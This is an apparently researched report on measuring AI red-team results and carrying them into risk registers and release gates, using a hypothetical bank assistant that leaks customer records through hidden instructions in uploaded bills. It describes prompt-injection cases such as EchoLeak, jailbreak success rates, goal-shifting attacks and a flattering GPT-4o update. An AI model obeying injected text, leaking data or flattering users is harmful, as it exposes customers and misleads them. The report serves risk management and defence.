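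These scores are public, many of them measure general ability, and a private report to a bank may well be more complete. The tool shows that omissions are common, but Reuel and colleagues did not test whether naming the decision makes anyone more likely to act. They interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff. The policy staff had little time for technical detail and wanted clear takeaways, so the tool presents the same record in a plain-language view and a technical one. The bank could likewise give the risk owner a half-page summary with the full record attached.

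### What six leaks in 200 attempts mean

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the unwanted result under stated conditions. For the bank it is 6/200, or 3%. Another 200 attempts would probably give a slightly different figure, so the record should include an interval. The Wilson interval suits small counts:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.03), n is the number of attempts (200), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%, so the true rate could be half the measured rate or double it.

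An attacker can also try more than once. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With 50 attempts, this is 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78%. Using the two ends of the interval instead of 3% gives 50% and 96%. A customer could make 50 attempts in an afternoon and would probably obtain somebody's record, though a committee that reads "3%" may think the leak is rare. To turn the rate into an expected loss, the risk staff would also have to estimate how often people will try.

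A success rate means little unless the record states how many attempts it allows, because repeated attempts can raise the rate sharply. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known comparison of two jailbreaks (methods of getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse), with published success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, the researchers who made the comparison sampled 392 responses to each harmful request and picked the one most likely to count as a success. For the second, they took one response per request. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries, so the gap between the published rates does not show that the first method is better.

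A test with no successes needs an interval too. Suppose a second attack on the bank's assistant fails all 300 times. If its true success rate were 1%, 300 failures in a row would still happen about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. The rule of three gives the same limit by dividing 3 by the number of attempts. At a rate of 1%, an attacker with 50 independent tries would still have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

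The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Claude Opus 5, a later Anthropic model, succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios. The result is impressive, but a rate that high would matter to a bank with a million customers.

### When attempts are not independent

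The 78% figure assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which may not be true of the bank's test. The tester used 20 wordings ten times each. Suppose all six leaks came from one wording, which worked six times in ten, while the other 19 never worked. An attacker who used that wording would probably succeed within two or three tries, while one who repeated any of the others 50 times may get nothing. The 3% average describes neither attacker, so the tester should record the results for each wording separately.

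Such clustering also makes the interval too narrow. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of attempts per wording, and ρ measures how alike the results for one wording are, from 0 (no more alike than results for different wordings) to 1 (identical). With ten attempts per wording and a ρ of 0.1, the bank's 200 attempts give about as much information as 105 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 1% to 8%. If one wording produced all six leaks, ρ would be around 0.56 and the 200 attempts would be equivalent to about 33 independent ones. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation and recommends a fuller statistical model where clustering is heavy.

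The results for Opus 4.6 show that this happens in practice. If every attempt in the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, more than 99.9% of attacks would have succeeded by the 50th attempt. The measured success rate was 78.6% after 200 attempts. The most likely explanation is that attacks succeeded quickly in some test cases and almost always failed in others.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds this variation into its forecast by estimating how the chance of success varies across harmful requests. From 100 attempts per request, its method predicted the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. The paper also found that an attack can have a lower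 success rate than another at first but a higher one after more attempts, in one case by the 15th. The experiments concerned jailbreaks, so the accuracy may not carry over to hidden instructions in a bill, but a tester could fit the same model to the 20 wordings.

A formula based on fixed wordings will understate the danger from an attacker who adapts. The bank's tester wrote the 20 wordings in advance and could not improve them during the test. A real attacker reads each refusal, changes the next bill and keeps whatever seems to help, so the fiftieth attempt may have a much better chance than the first. Willison (2026), discussing a case in which 6,000 attempts at prompt injection had failed, warned that this was no guarantee against somebody with a more sophisticated approach. The rule of three would put the upper limit on the success rate at 0.05%, but only for attempts like those 6,000.

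The record should therefore include the attacker's skill. According to VentureBeat, 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. The attacker was an adaptive tool from the security company Gray Swan. The rate for the earlier model, Opus 4.6, was zero in a coding environment, but readers cannot tell from these two figures alone whether the newer model was weaker or its attacker was stronger.

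Kaur proposes counting an adaptive campaign as a single trial, even if an expert sends a hundred messages, each building on the last. A second trial means starting again with a different tester or a new random seed. The bank could give five testers two days each, keep them from sharing notes, and report how many reached the dummy record.

Even five trials can be informative, because one skilled campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign is then as informative as about 4,400 clean results from fixed prompts aimed at a harm with a rate of one in a thousand. These percentages are invented, and a tester would have to measure the real ones. To measure the success rate against unsafe systems, the bank could have the testers attack a copy of the assistant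 that engineers know to be leaky. If they can't break into that copy, their failure against the real one is weak evidence that it is safe. The success rate against acceptable systems is harder to measure, because it requires a system that the bank already knows to be acceptable.

### Errors in judging success

A program can search replies for the dummy customer's details, but misleading advice about overdraft fees is harder to recognise. Testers often use a second language model, known as a judge, to look for it, because having people read thousands of replies would take too long and cost too much.

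A judge can miss real successes, and it can count harmless replies as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show how the two errors combine:

measured rate = (true rate × share of successes caught) + ((1 − true rate) × share of failures wrongly flagged)

Suppose the bank's testers try to draw out misleading fee advice 200 times, and the judge flags six replies. The judge catches 90% of bad replies and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. The measured rate is 3%, but the corrected rate is (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 1.1%, so around four of the six flags are probably false alarms. The correction lowers the estimated chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts from 78% to about 44%. The 2% error rate has a large effect here because nearly all the replies are harmless, and the judge could wrongly flag any of them.

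Judges can also distort comparisons. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. But the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so their measured failure rates are 60% and 46%.

The accuracy of automated judges depends on which replies they have to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on the outputs of attacked models, and found that on average the judges did little better than chance. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for false alarms. The sample was hard because it contained only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. Accuracy across all replies, including plain refusals, would probably be higher. The models and judges were also older,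 with openly available weights. Even so, errors on flagged replies matter a great deal, because those replies are the ones counted as successful attacks.

Adding more judges may not help much. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found cases where the judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) concludes that majority voting is not a general remedy because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) suggests having people label a sample of replies, using the labels to estimate both of the judge's error rates, and correcting the measured rate and its confidence interval.

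With only 200 replies, the bank can instead have a member of staff who knows the fee rules read all six flagged replies and a random selection of the other 194, which takes less work. The record should give the judge's model, version and instructions, and the results of that check. If the bank changes its judge before the next test, the success rate could rise or fall even though the assistant hasn't changed, and without these details readers might not know why.

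## From a test finding to an entry in the risk register

Before the bank can enter the tester's 3% leak rate in its risk register, somebody has to convert it into a likelihood, a cost and a plan for dealing with the risk. The costs, the number of attacks and the bank's limits in the following example are invented.

### Grouping findings and naming the harm

Suppose the bank's testers file three findings in September. Hidden text in an uploaded bill leaks another customer's record, and so does an instruction typed straight into the chat. The call-centre assistant, which uses the same lookup tool, leaks a record when a member of staff pastes in a customer's email. All three leaks happen because the tool can read every account. Risk staff should open one register entry and link the three tickets to it. A good test for grouping findings is whether a single repair would close them all. Repairing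 the lookup tool would not fix the misquoted overdraft fees, so they need their own entry.

Grouping also stops the bank from counting the same loss three times, but it can be hard to do from the testers' labels alone. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, found that researchers often give different names to the same attack idea. Gautam describes the opposite problem in *Advancing AI Red Teaming*, where testers who file a complex prompt injection under an older web-security category lose the detail of how the system failed. A sentence describing the cause is therefore more useful in the register than a category name.

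The entry then has to describe the harm in terms the business can cost. "Indirect prompt injection" becomes "the bank discloses one customer's name, address and balance to another person". The bank would have to investigate, tell the customer, pay compensation and cover any resulting fraud. The bank estimates the average cost at £5,000 per successful attack.

That figure excludes harm to the customer. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that general risk standards define risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, while safety standards define it by the probability and severity of harm to people. For a customer who has moved to escape a violent partner, a leaked address could be far worse than the bank's £5,000 figure suggests. The entry should describe this harm separately, even if nobody can express it in money.

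### What CVSS measures

Many security teams would attach a Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score to the finding and leave somebody else to estimate the costs. CVSS is the standard way to score software flaws, from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 are Medium, from 7.0 High and from 9.0 Critical. An assessor chooses from fixed options for how the attacker reaches the system, how complex the attack is, what access it needs and whether a victim has to do anything. The assessor also rates the damage to confidentiality, integrity (whether the attacker can alter data) and availability. A published formula turns these choices into the base score, which is the number people usually quote.

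Under version 3.1, the bank's leak is a remote attack that needs a customer login but no action by the victim, and it seriously damages only confidentiality. The formula gives a score of 6.5, which is rated Medium.

The 3% success rate barely affects this score. The closest metric to a success rate is attack complexity, which can only be low, for attacks that work reliably, or high, for attacks that depend on conditions outside the attacker's control. Choosing "high" lowers the score to 5.3, which is still Medium. An attack that worked 30% of the time could get the same score.

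Two assessors can also score the same flaw differently. EchoLeak was a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could exploit it by sending a malicious email, which the assistant would later read while answering a routine question. Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) gives Microsoft's score of 9.3 (Critical). Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711*, an entry in another vulnerability tracker, gives a score of 7.5 (High).

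Both scores use version 3.1, and both treat the attack as remote and easy, with no login or click required. But Microsoft's score also assumes that the damage spreads beyond the flawed component, which raises it from 7.5 to 8.6, and that the attacker can alter some data, which raises it to 9.3. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *From Description to Score*, describe manual scoring as slow and often subjective. They tested language models as an alternative, using more than 31,000 published flaws, and concluded that reliable automated scoring needs fuller descriptions of each flaw.

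### Where CVSS fits AI findings badly

Some attacks on language models do not fit any of the CVSS options well. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) gives two examples: prompts that run up the operator's computing bill, and agents that get stuck calling tools in a loop. The paper used CVSS 3.1 and had to approximate these attacks with the closest options, so quite different attacks received similar scores and the ranking was less useful.

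CVSS base scores measure severity and leave out likelihood. *LLM in the Middle* gives the example of a malicious insider. The insider's attack gets the same score whether a company runs the model on its own machines or on a supplier's, although more people have access in the second case. Organisations can adjust a base score for their own circumstances, but CVSS has no setting for how often an attack succeeds.

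Low scores can be misleading too. *SkillVetBench* (2026) examined add-ons that give AI agents new skills. Data-exposure flaws had an average CVSS 4.0 score of 1.84, compared with 4.16 for command injection, but a language model acting as judge still rated them suspicious. *SkillVetBench* argues that CVSS cannot represent instructions that lead an agent to send data out. The judge could be wrong, so the disagreement alone doesn't prove that the scores were too low, but it is a reason for the bank not to dismiss a data leak because of its score.

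Harmful answers are the test findings that fit worst into a severity score based on stolen data, altered records and service outages. If a bank's assistant misquotes an overdraft fee, none of the three has occurred. An assessor who enters "none" for each gets a score of zero, however much money the customer loses.

### Severity schemes made for AI

OWASP, the foundation behind the AI Exchange, is developing a scoring system called AIVSS for AI agents. It released version 0.8 in March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. AIVSS starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and adds to it according to what the agent can do:

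AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T) × M

F is the sum of ten factors, including autonomy, memory and access to tools, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T depends on how developed the attack is, and is 0.97 if somebody has shown that it works. M ranges from 1.0 for weak or absent controls to 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually shift a long-running assistant's goal until the assistant gives inaccurate results. CVSS rates this finding 2.1, or Low, because the attack is difficult and the direct damage is small. The assistant's factors add up to 6.5, so AIVSS adds (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0. The final score is 7.1, or High. A team ranking its findings by CVSS score would reach this one last, but would treat it as urgent if it used AIVSS. OWASP advises that in such cases, limiting the agent's memory or autonomy will reduce the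 risk more than patching the flaw.

AIVSS may give too many findings the top rating. Across OWASP's ten worked examples, CVSS rates three Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low, while AIVSS rates seven Critical and three High. OWASP tells users to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, so those seven would all have equal priority. The examples cover OWASP's core risks and assume weak controls or none, so everyday findings should score lower.

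The scheme also gives zero points for tools that can only read data. The bank's read-only lookup tool would add nothing to the score, even though its access to every account causes the leak.

OWASP suggests entering AIVSS scores in the risk register, but a score cannot be converted into money. OWASP warns that the scores show only rank order, so the step from 5 to 6 does not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10, and averaging scores is meaningless. Even the best controls reduce a score by no more than a third, a limit OWASP calls provisional.

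Large vendors publish simpler rules for the AI bugs that outsiders report to them. Microsoft announced its own in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). Under the current rules, Microsoft rates a prompt injection by what it lets the attacker do. An attack that steals another user's data is Critical if it needs no user interaction, and Important, one level lower, if a user has to click on something.

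Under those rules, the bank's leak would be Critical, because a customer's record can leak without the customer doing anything. CVSS 3.1 rates the same leak Medium, and both ratings are correct on their own scales. Microsoft's depends mainly on what data is stolen and whether the victim has to click anything, while the CVSS score is lower because the attacker needs a login and cannot alter or disable anything. If the tester reports "Critical" and the risk staff look up "Medium", they could spend a meeting arguing about the leak without realising that they are using different scales.

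Microsoft's rules are less useful for harmful answers. They list categories such as hate speech and self-harm, but a report is either in or out of scope for investigation, with no severity rating. The bank would have to decide for itself how serious a misquoted fee is.

Developers have begun to write scales for rating jailbreaks as well. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a draft that Anthropic published in July 2026. The scale has five levels, from 0 to 4, and covers jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Assessors consider how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily somebody could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. They may raise the calculated level but not lower it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar system in November, according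 to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). These scales measure what a model could help somebody do elsewhere, so they are of little use for rating a leak from the bank's own records.

People still argue about severity when they have a published scale. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave draws on his experience at FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release. He reports that developers listen to findings but dispute their severity, and do not guarantee that they will act. This is only the testers' account, but a product owner at a bank has similar reasons to argue for a lower rating.

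### Estimating the expected loss

The bank can use the test result more directly by estimating how much the leak would cost in an average year:

expected annual loss = attack campaigns per year × chance that a campaign succeeds × cost of a success

The bank assumes 20 campaigns a year, each with 50 attempts. If attempts are independent and the leak rate is 3%, each campaign has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

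20 × 0.78 × £5,000 = £78,000

The two ends of the test interval gave a 50% and a 96% chance of success, so the expected loss is between about £50,000 and £96,000.

The next step is to record the controls already in place. The tester measured the 3% rate with the hidden-text filter switched on, so the £78,000 already accounts for the filter, and reducing the figure further would count the filter twice. Before engineers added the filter, 14 of 50 attempts leaked data. At that rate almost every campaign would succeed, and the expected loss would be about £100,000. The filter cut the success rate per attempt by almost 90% but the expected loss by only about 22%, because an attacker can keep trying.

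A register entry that lists "hidden-text filter" as a control without the test results could easily make the filter seem more effective than it is. AIVSS sensibly treats controls as weak unless the assessor can show that they work.

The £78,000 is the residual risk with the filter in place, and the bank now compares it with its risk appetite. Suppose leadership has set a limit of £25,000 a year for this kind of loss. Ziosi and colleagues place the choice of such criteria in the planning stage, before anyone analyses a particular risk. A bank that chose its limit after seeing the £78,000 would be tempted to set it just above that figure. Even the low end of the range is twice the limit, so more precise testing would not change the decision. The bank has to reduce the risk or have someone with suitable authority accept it.

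Engineers add a check that compares each reply with the logged-in customer's details and blocks any mismatch. The check misses a few replies where the assistant has reworded the information. In a new test, the leak rate falls to 0.2% per attempt. The chance that a campaign succeeds is now 1 − 0.998^50, or about 9.5%, and the expected loss is about £9,500.

| | Before the new check | After the new check |
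|---|---|---|
| Leak rate per attempt | 3% | 0.2% |
| Chance that a 50-attempt campaign succeeds | 78% | 9.5% |
| Successful campaigns per year | 15.6 | 1.9 |
| Expected annual loss | £78,000 | £9,500 |
| Risk appetite | £25,000 | £25,000 |

The new figure is well inside the limit, but it is also uncertain. If the tester saw two leaks in 1,000 attempts, the Wilson interval for the leak rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.7%, which puts the expected loss between about £2,700 and £31,000. The upper end is above the bank's risk appetite. Four leaks in 2,000 attempts would give the same rate but lower the upper end of the expected loss to about £23,000.

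Before the test, the bank can work out how many attempts the tester needs. An expected loss of £25,000 corresponds to a leak rate of about 0.57% per attempt, so the test has to show that the true rate is lower. By the rule of three, about 525 attempts with no leaks would be enough.

### What a red-amber-green grid hides

Many registers use words and colours instead of amounts. Suppose that on the bank's grid, "likely" means at least once a year, "minor" means a loss of £1,000 to £10,000 per event, and a risk that is both likely and minor is amber.

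Each successful leak costs the bank £5,000, and the new check reduces the number from about 16 a year to about two. The expected loss falls by 88%, to below the bank's risk appetite, but the leak stays amber in the register, so a manager could not use the register to justify the cost of the check.

The colour can also make very different risks look alike. One £1,000 loss a year and sixteen £10,000 losses a year would both be amber on this grid, although the second costs 160 times as much. More rows and columns would help, but risks in the same cell would still differ greatly. Grids are quick to fill in and can be good enough for a first sort of several hundred risks, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether to pay for a particular control.

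### The case against such numbers

The figure of 20 campaigns a year is the least reliable number in the calculation. It is a guess, because before launch only the bank's own testers have attacked the assistant. The expected loss would be £7,800 with two campaigns a year, which is within the bank's risk appetite without any new control, and £780,000 with 200. This uncertainty is far larger than the uncertainty from the test, so the expected loss is still a guess even though the leak rate was measured carefully.

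But the bank doesn't need the exact number of campaigns. The loss passes £25,000 at between six and seven a year without the new check, and at about 52 with it. The fraud team can therefore ask whether more than six people a year are likely to try this, which is easier than predicting the number and which they may be able to judge from experience with other channels. After launch, the bank can replace the guess with a count of the attempts it detects, although it will miss some.

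Averages also hide rare, very large losses. Suppose 99 out of 100 successful attacks cost £2,000, and the other costs £302,000 because the attacker uses the trick to copy many records. The average cost per attack is still £5,000 and the expected annual loss is still £78,000. In most years, though, the bank would lose about £31,000, and in roughly one year in seven it would lose more than £300,000. A risk appetite stated only as an annual average doesn't limit how much the bank could lose in one of those bad years.

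The bank could add a second limit, such as no more than a 5% chance each year of a single loss above £250,000. The leak would carry about a 14% chance of such a loss before the new check, which is over the limit, and about 2% afterwards, which is within it. Both estimates depend on another guess, about how often an attack becomes a large one.

A rating in words depends on the same guesses. Somebody who rates the leak "likely" has assumed something about how many attackers there will be, and somebody who rates it "minor" has assumed that the expensive case will not happen. The register doesn't show these assumptions, so the fraud team cannot correct them, whereas anyone can challenge a stated figure such as "20 campaigns a year".

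A committee may mistake £78,000 for a measurement, so the entry should show the range, who supplied each estimate and which estimates came from a test. With that information, the calculation is more useful than a colour rating for a finding like this one, where testers have measured a success rate.

The method can also cover some behaviour failures, often with less guesswork about frequency. For example, the bank can use its own logs to count how many questions customers ask the assistant about overdraft fees. If they ask 40,000 a year, 0.5% of the answers are wrong and each wrong answer costs the bank £30 to put right, the expected annual loss is £6,000. The method works badly for harms that nobody should price, such as an answer that encourages a customer to hurt themselves. A strict rule about what the assistant must never do suits those harms better than an annual budget.

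### Owner, treatment and review date

The entry needs an owner with the authority and budget to act. For the leak, that is the head of digital banking. The bank's approval rules determine whether the owner may also accept the risk.

The treatment is what the bank will do about the risk. It can reduce the risk, avoid it by removing document uploads, transfer it through insurance, or accept it. Ziosi and colleagues use "mitigation" only for steps that reduce harm, which excludes insurance and acceptance. The distinction is useful here because an insurer could repay the bank's £5,000, but a stranger would still have the customer's address. The bank might add the output check before launch and restrict the lookup tool within three months, with a named engineer responsible for each.

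A register entry needs triggers for reassessment as well as a review date. OWASP recommends a new assessment at scheduled reviews, whenever an organisation adds a tool, model or outside connection, and when new attack techniques appear.

A rating can go out of date even if the system stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The bank's risk could instead rise. If somebody posts a working version of the hidden text online, the number of campaigns could grow from 20 a year to 200.

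### How often findings reach the register

No published figure seems to exist for the share of AI test findings that end up in a risk register. The surveys by IANS, SANS and the Cloud Security Alliance covered policies, teams and testing, but did not track individual findings from the test report to the register.

The most direct account comes from Gautam, who works for HackerOne, a security-testing firm that sells automated reports matching each test finding to risk and compliance frameworks. He writes that turning findings into entries in these frameworks is still manual and error-prone, and that organisations often do it with inconsistent spreadsheets. His description is plausible and fits the interview research on missing skills, but he doesn't say how many findings are lost in the process. Matching a finding to a clause in a framework shows which rule it concerns, but the bank would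 still have to estimate how often an attack will happen and what it will cost.

Other figures are less direct evidence. HackerOne, which surveyed 303 security leaders at large companies in early 2026, reports that fewer than half of security teams test continuously for prompt injection. Teams that do not test have no new findings to enter in the register. The IANS finding that few organisations recertify their inventory of AI tools is weaker evidence, because a list of approved tools is not a risk register. Still, an organisation that rarely updates one may well neglect the other.

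A company could measure its own rate quite easily by checking whether each serious finding from last year's AI tests has a matching register entry with an owner, a treatment and a review date. Several findings can share one entry, as the bank's three leaks should, so the company would need to count the findings that link to an entry rather than compare the lengths of the two lists.

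## How test results are made to count in a release decision

A finding can be recorded in the risk register with an owner, a treatment and a review date, and the assistant can still go live unchanged. To affect the launch, the finding has to reach someone who can stop the launch and who agreed beforehand what would make them do so. A release gate provides this by holding the system back until it meets stated conditions.

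### The parts of a release gate

Each release condition specifies a test, the configuration it applies to, the number of attempts and the result that counts as a pass. Under the condition the bank has already written, any leak through an uploaded document keeps uploads off until engineers restrict the lookup tool. The bank still has to set the number of attempts, because a test with too few can miss a leak. About 525 attempts without a leak would show that the leak rate is within the bank's risk appetite. The bank asks for 1,000 to leave a margin for attackers who are more inventive than its testers.

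The gate must also separate blocking tests, which stop a release when they fail, from tracked tests, whose results people only monitor. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's blocking tests mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results "more to track overall progress". After withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users, it promised to let such behaviour block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the usage figures looked good.

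Tracking makes sense for a new test whose normal range nobody knows yet. The bank might track the assistant's tone for three months before setting a pass mark. But it should label every test as blocking or tracked in advance, or someone could relabel a blocking test as tracked after it fails.

Somebody also needs the authority to refuse a release. The bank gives it to the chief risk officer rather than the head of digital banking, who has a stake in launching on time. Nothing launches without the chief risk officer's signature, so a junior tester doesn't have to win an argument to stop a release. Few of the testers Ren and colleagues interviewed were in a position to win one.

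Some systems will go live despite a failed condition, and if the gate has no official route for exceptions, people will bypass it. A risk acceptance records who signed it, which extra safeguards apply and when it expires. It should also state what happens on that date. If expiry triggers no action, the entry is marked as expired but the service keeps running as before. Under the bank's rule, the feature switches off at expiry unless it has passed a new test or the chief risk officer has signed again. The bank also lists conditions that nobody may waive, including those covering leaks of customer data.

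### Thresholds chosen after the result

With the output check in place, the tester records two leaks in 1,000 uploads, so the condition fails. The head of digital banking points out that this implies an expected loss of about £9,500 a year, well below the bank's £25,000 limit, and proposes launching uploads anyway.

A similar, reasonable-sounding proposal could be made for much worse results. Six leaks in 1,000 would imply an expected loss of about £26,000. Someone could then argue that 18 attack campaigns a year was more realistic than 20, which would reduce the expected loss to about £23,000.

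The bank can calculate how much protection a fixed rule gives. An assistant that leaks on 0.57% of attempts, the most the bank can tolerate, has a 0.3% chance of getting through 1,000 independent attempts without a leak. If the committee picks the pass mark after seeing the number of leaks, nobody can calculate that chance, because it depends on how much the committee wants to launch.

Repeated testing can weaken a fixed rule too. An assistant with a 0.2% leak rate has about a 14% chance of completing 1,000 attempts without a leak. If the team may run the test five times and submit the best result, the chance of passing rises to about 52%. The rule should therefore count every run, and allow a fresh start only after engineers have changed the system.

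*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at xAI, the developer of the Grok models. A draft of xAI's safety framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds. The final framework, published in August, omitted them. Their removal left outsiders with no figures to compare the model with, though the sequence of events does not prove that the test results caused the change.

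The bank may have good reason to change a threshold, for example if an automated judge turns out to have flagged harmless replies. It can allow for this by recording the old and new thresholds and the reason for the change, and by requiring the chief risk officer's approval. Where possible, the new threshold should apply from the next release.

### Who decides at the developers

Several developers of advanced models have published the rules for their own release gates. The rules concern catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, but their division of roles is also relevant to a bank. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current in December.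 The entries below for OpenAI and for version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follow Stelling and colleagues.

| Developer | Who reviews the evidence | Who decides | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee | Company leadership | The advisory group, through its recommendations; the board, which can reverse a decision |
| Anthropic | In-house experts, who draft a risk report and collect criticism from colleagues | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff, through that criticism; in one special case, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
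| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | No named person or body | No named person or body |

OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the advisory group, so the group's objection may have little effect unless the board acts on it.

At Anthropic, the two executives make the decision, and the board and the trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of it afterwards. The decision needs their approval only if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models pose little marginal risk, that is, add little to the risk that other developers' models already pose. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, points out that Anthropic can say in its risk reports that the industry's risk is unacceptably high and still go ahead. Anthropic publishes the reports every three to six months instead of with each release, although a significantly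 more capable model requires a separate analysis.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils. Version 3.0 replaced those names with the general phrase in the table, so outsiders cannot tell from the document who decides, though the company may well know.

According to Stelling and colleagues, Amazon's framework requires that any result above the critical threshold go to the senior vice-president for the model development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. The security officer and legal counsel work outside the team that built the model, which makes it harder for that team to conceal a result. But receiving a report does not in itself give any of the three a veto. Amazon also commits to retesting the model with its safeguards in place.

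The developers are much less specific about pass marks. No company that Stelling and colleagues assessed had set a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet say in detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, and instead asks for a strong argument for safety. The bank can set a pass mark more easily because it knows which records it must protect and can plant a dummy record among them.

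A developer can still choose who bears the burden of proof. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out critical capabilities in a coming model called Astra. A rule that takes effect when tests cannot rule out a danger is stricter than one that requires proof of it. The bank's demand for 1,000 clean attempts works in the same way.

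Developers also hold models back without any published threshold. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that no specific incident prompted the delay. Amodei could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The delay put caution ahead of speed, but the company itself decides whether its progress is satisfactory. Outsiders may get a better view of the evidence in future. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access much like an employee's,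 as he had proposed earlier.

### How the written commitments scored

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk, and each area counted equally. They scored each criterion from 0% (the framework does not mention it) to 100%, and gave firm promises higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider".

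Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the demanding standard only partly explains the low scores. Companies had also failed to adopt commitments that others had already made.

The frameworks scored comparatively well on decision procedures. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for their protocols for deciding whether to proceed or stop, and six, including Amazon, scored 75%. They scored much lower on having people who could challenge management, with seven companies at 10% or less and none above 50%. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, as only Anthropic described such a post in detail, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's officer was meant to make decisions or to challenge them.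 Seven companies, including OpenAI, scored zero for internal audit.

These scores measure what companies wrote, which can differ from what they do. A company with strong internal checks would score badly if its public document were short, and a company could score well even if it broke its promises. xAI, for instance, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. The scoring also required judgement, and SaferAI, which did the scoring, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy. Version 3 dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do, although Anthropic explained its reasons at length.

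The contrast between procedures and people is the most useful result for a bank. A bank could easily copy a decision procedure from one of these documents and still have nobody able to refuse a release.

### What remains unsettled in justifying a release

Even when someone can refuse a release, it may be unclear what evidence should persuade them to approve it. Ziosi and colleagues identify several open problems here, some of which also affect deployers.

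Some developers stop a release when a test result crosses a threshold, while others require stronger safeguards. Many leave out the safety margin that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks for. The margin should allow for tests that failed to reveal a model's full abilities, safeguards that attackers get around, and improvements made to the model after its assessment. In aviation, by contrast, a regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for the whole industry.

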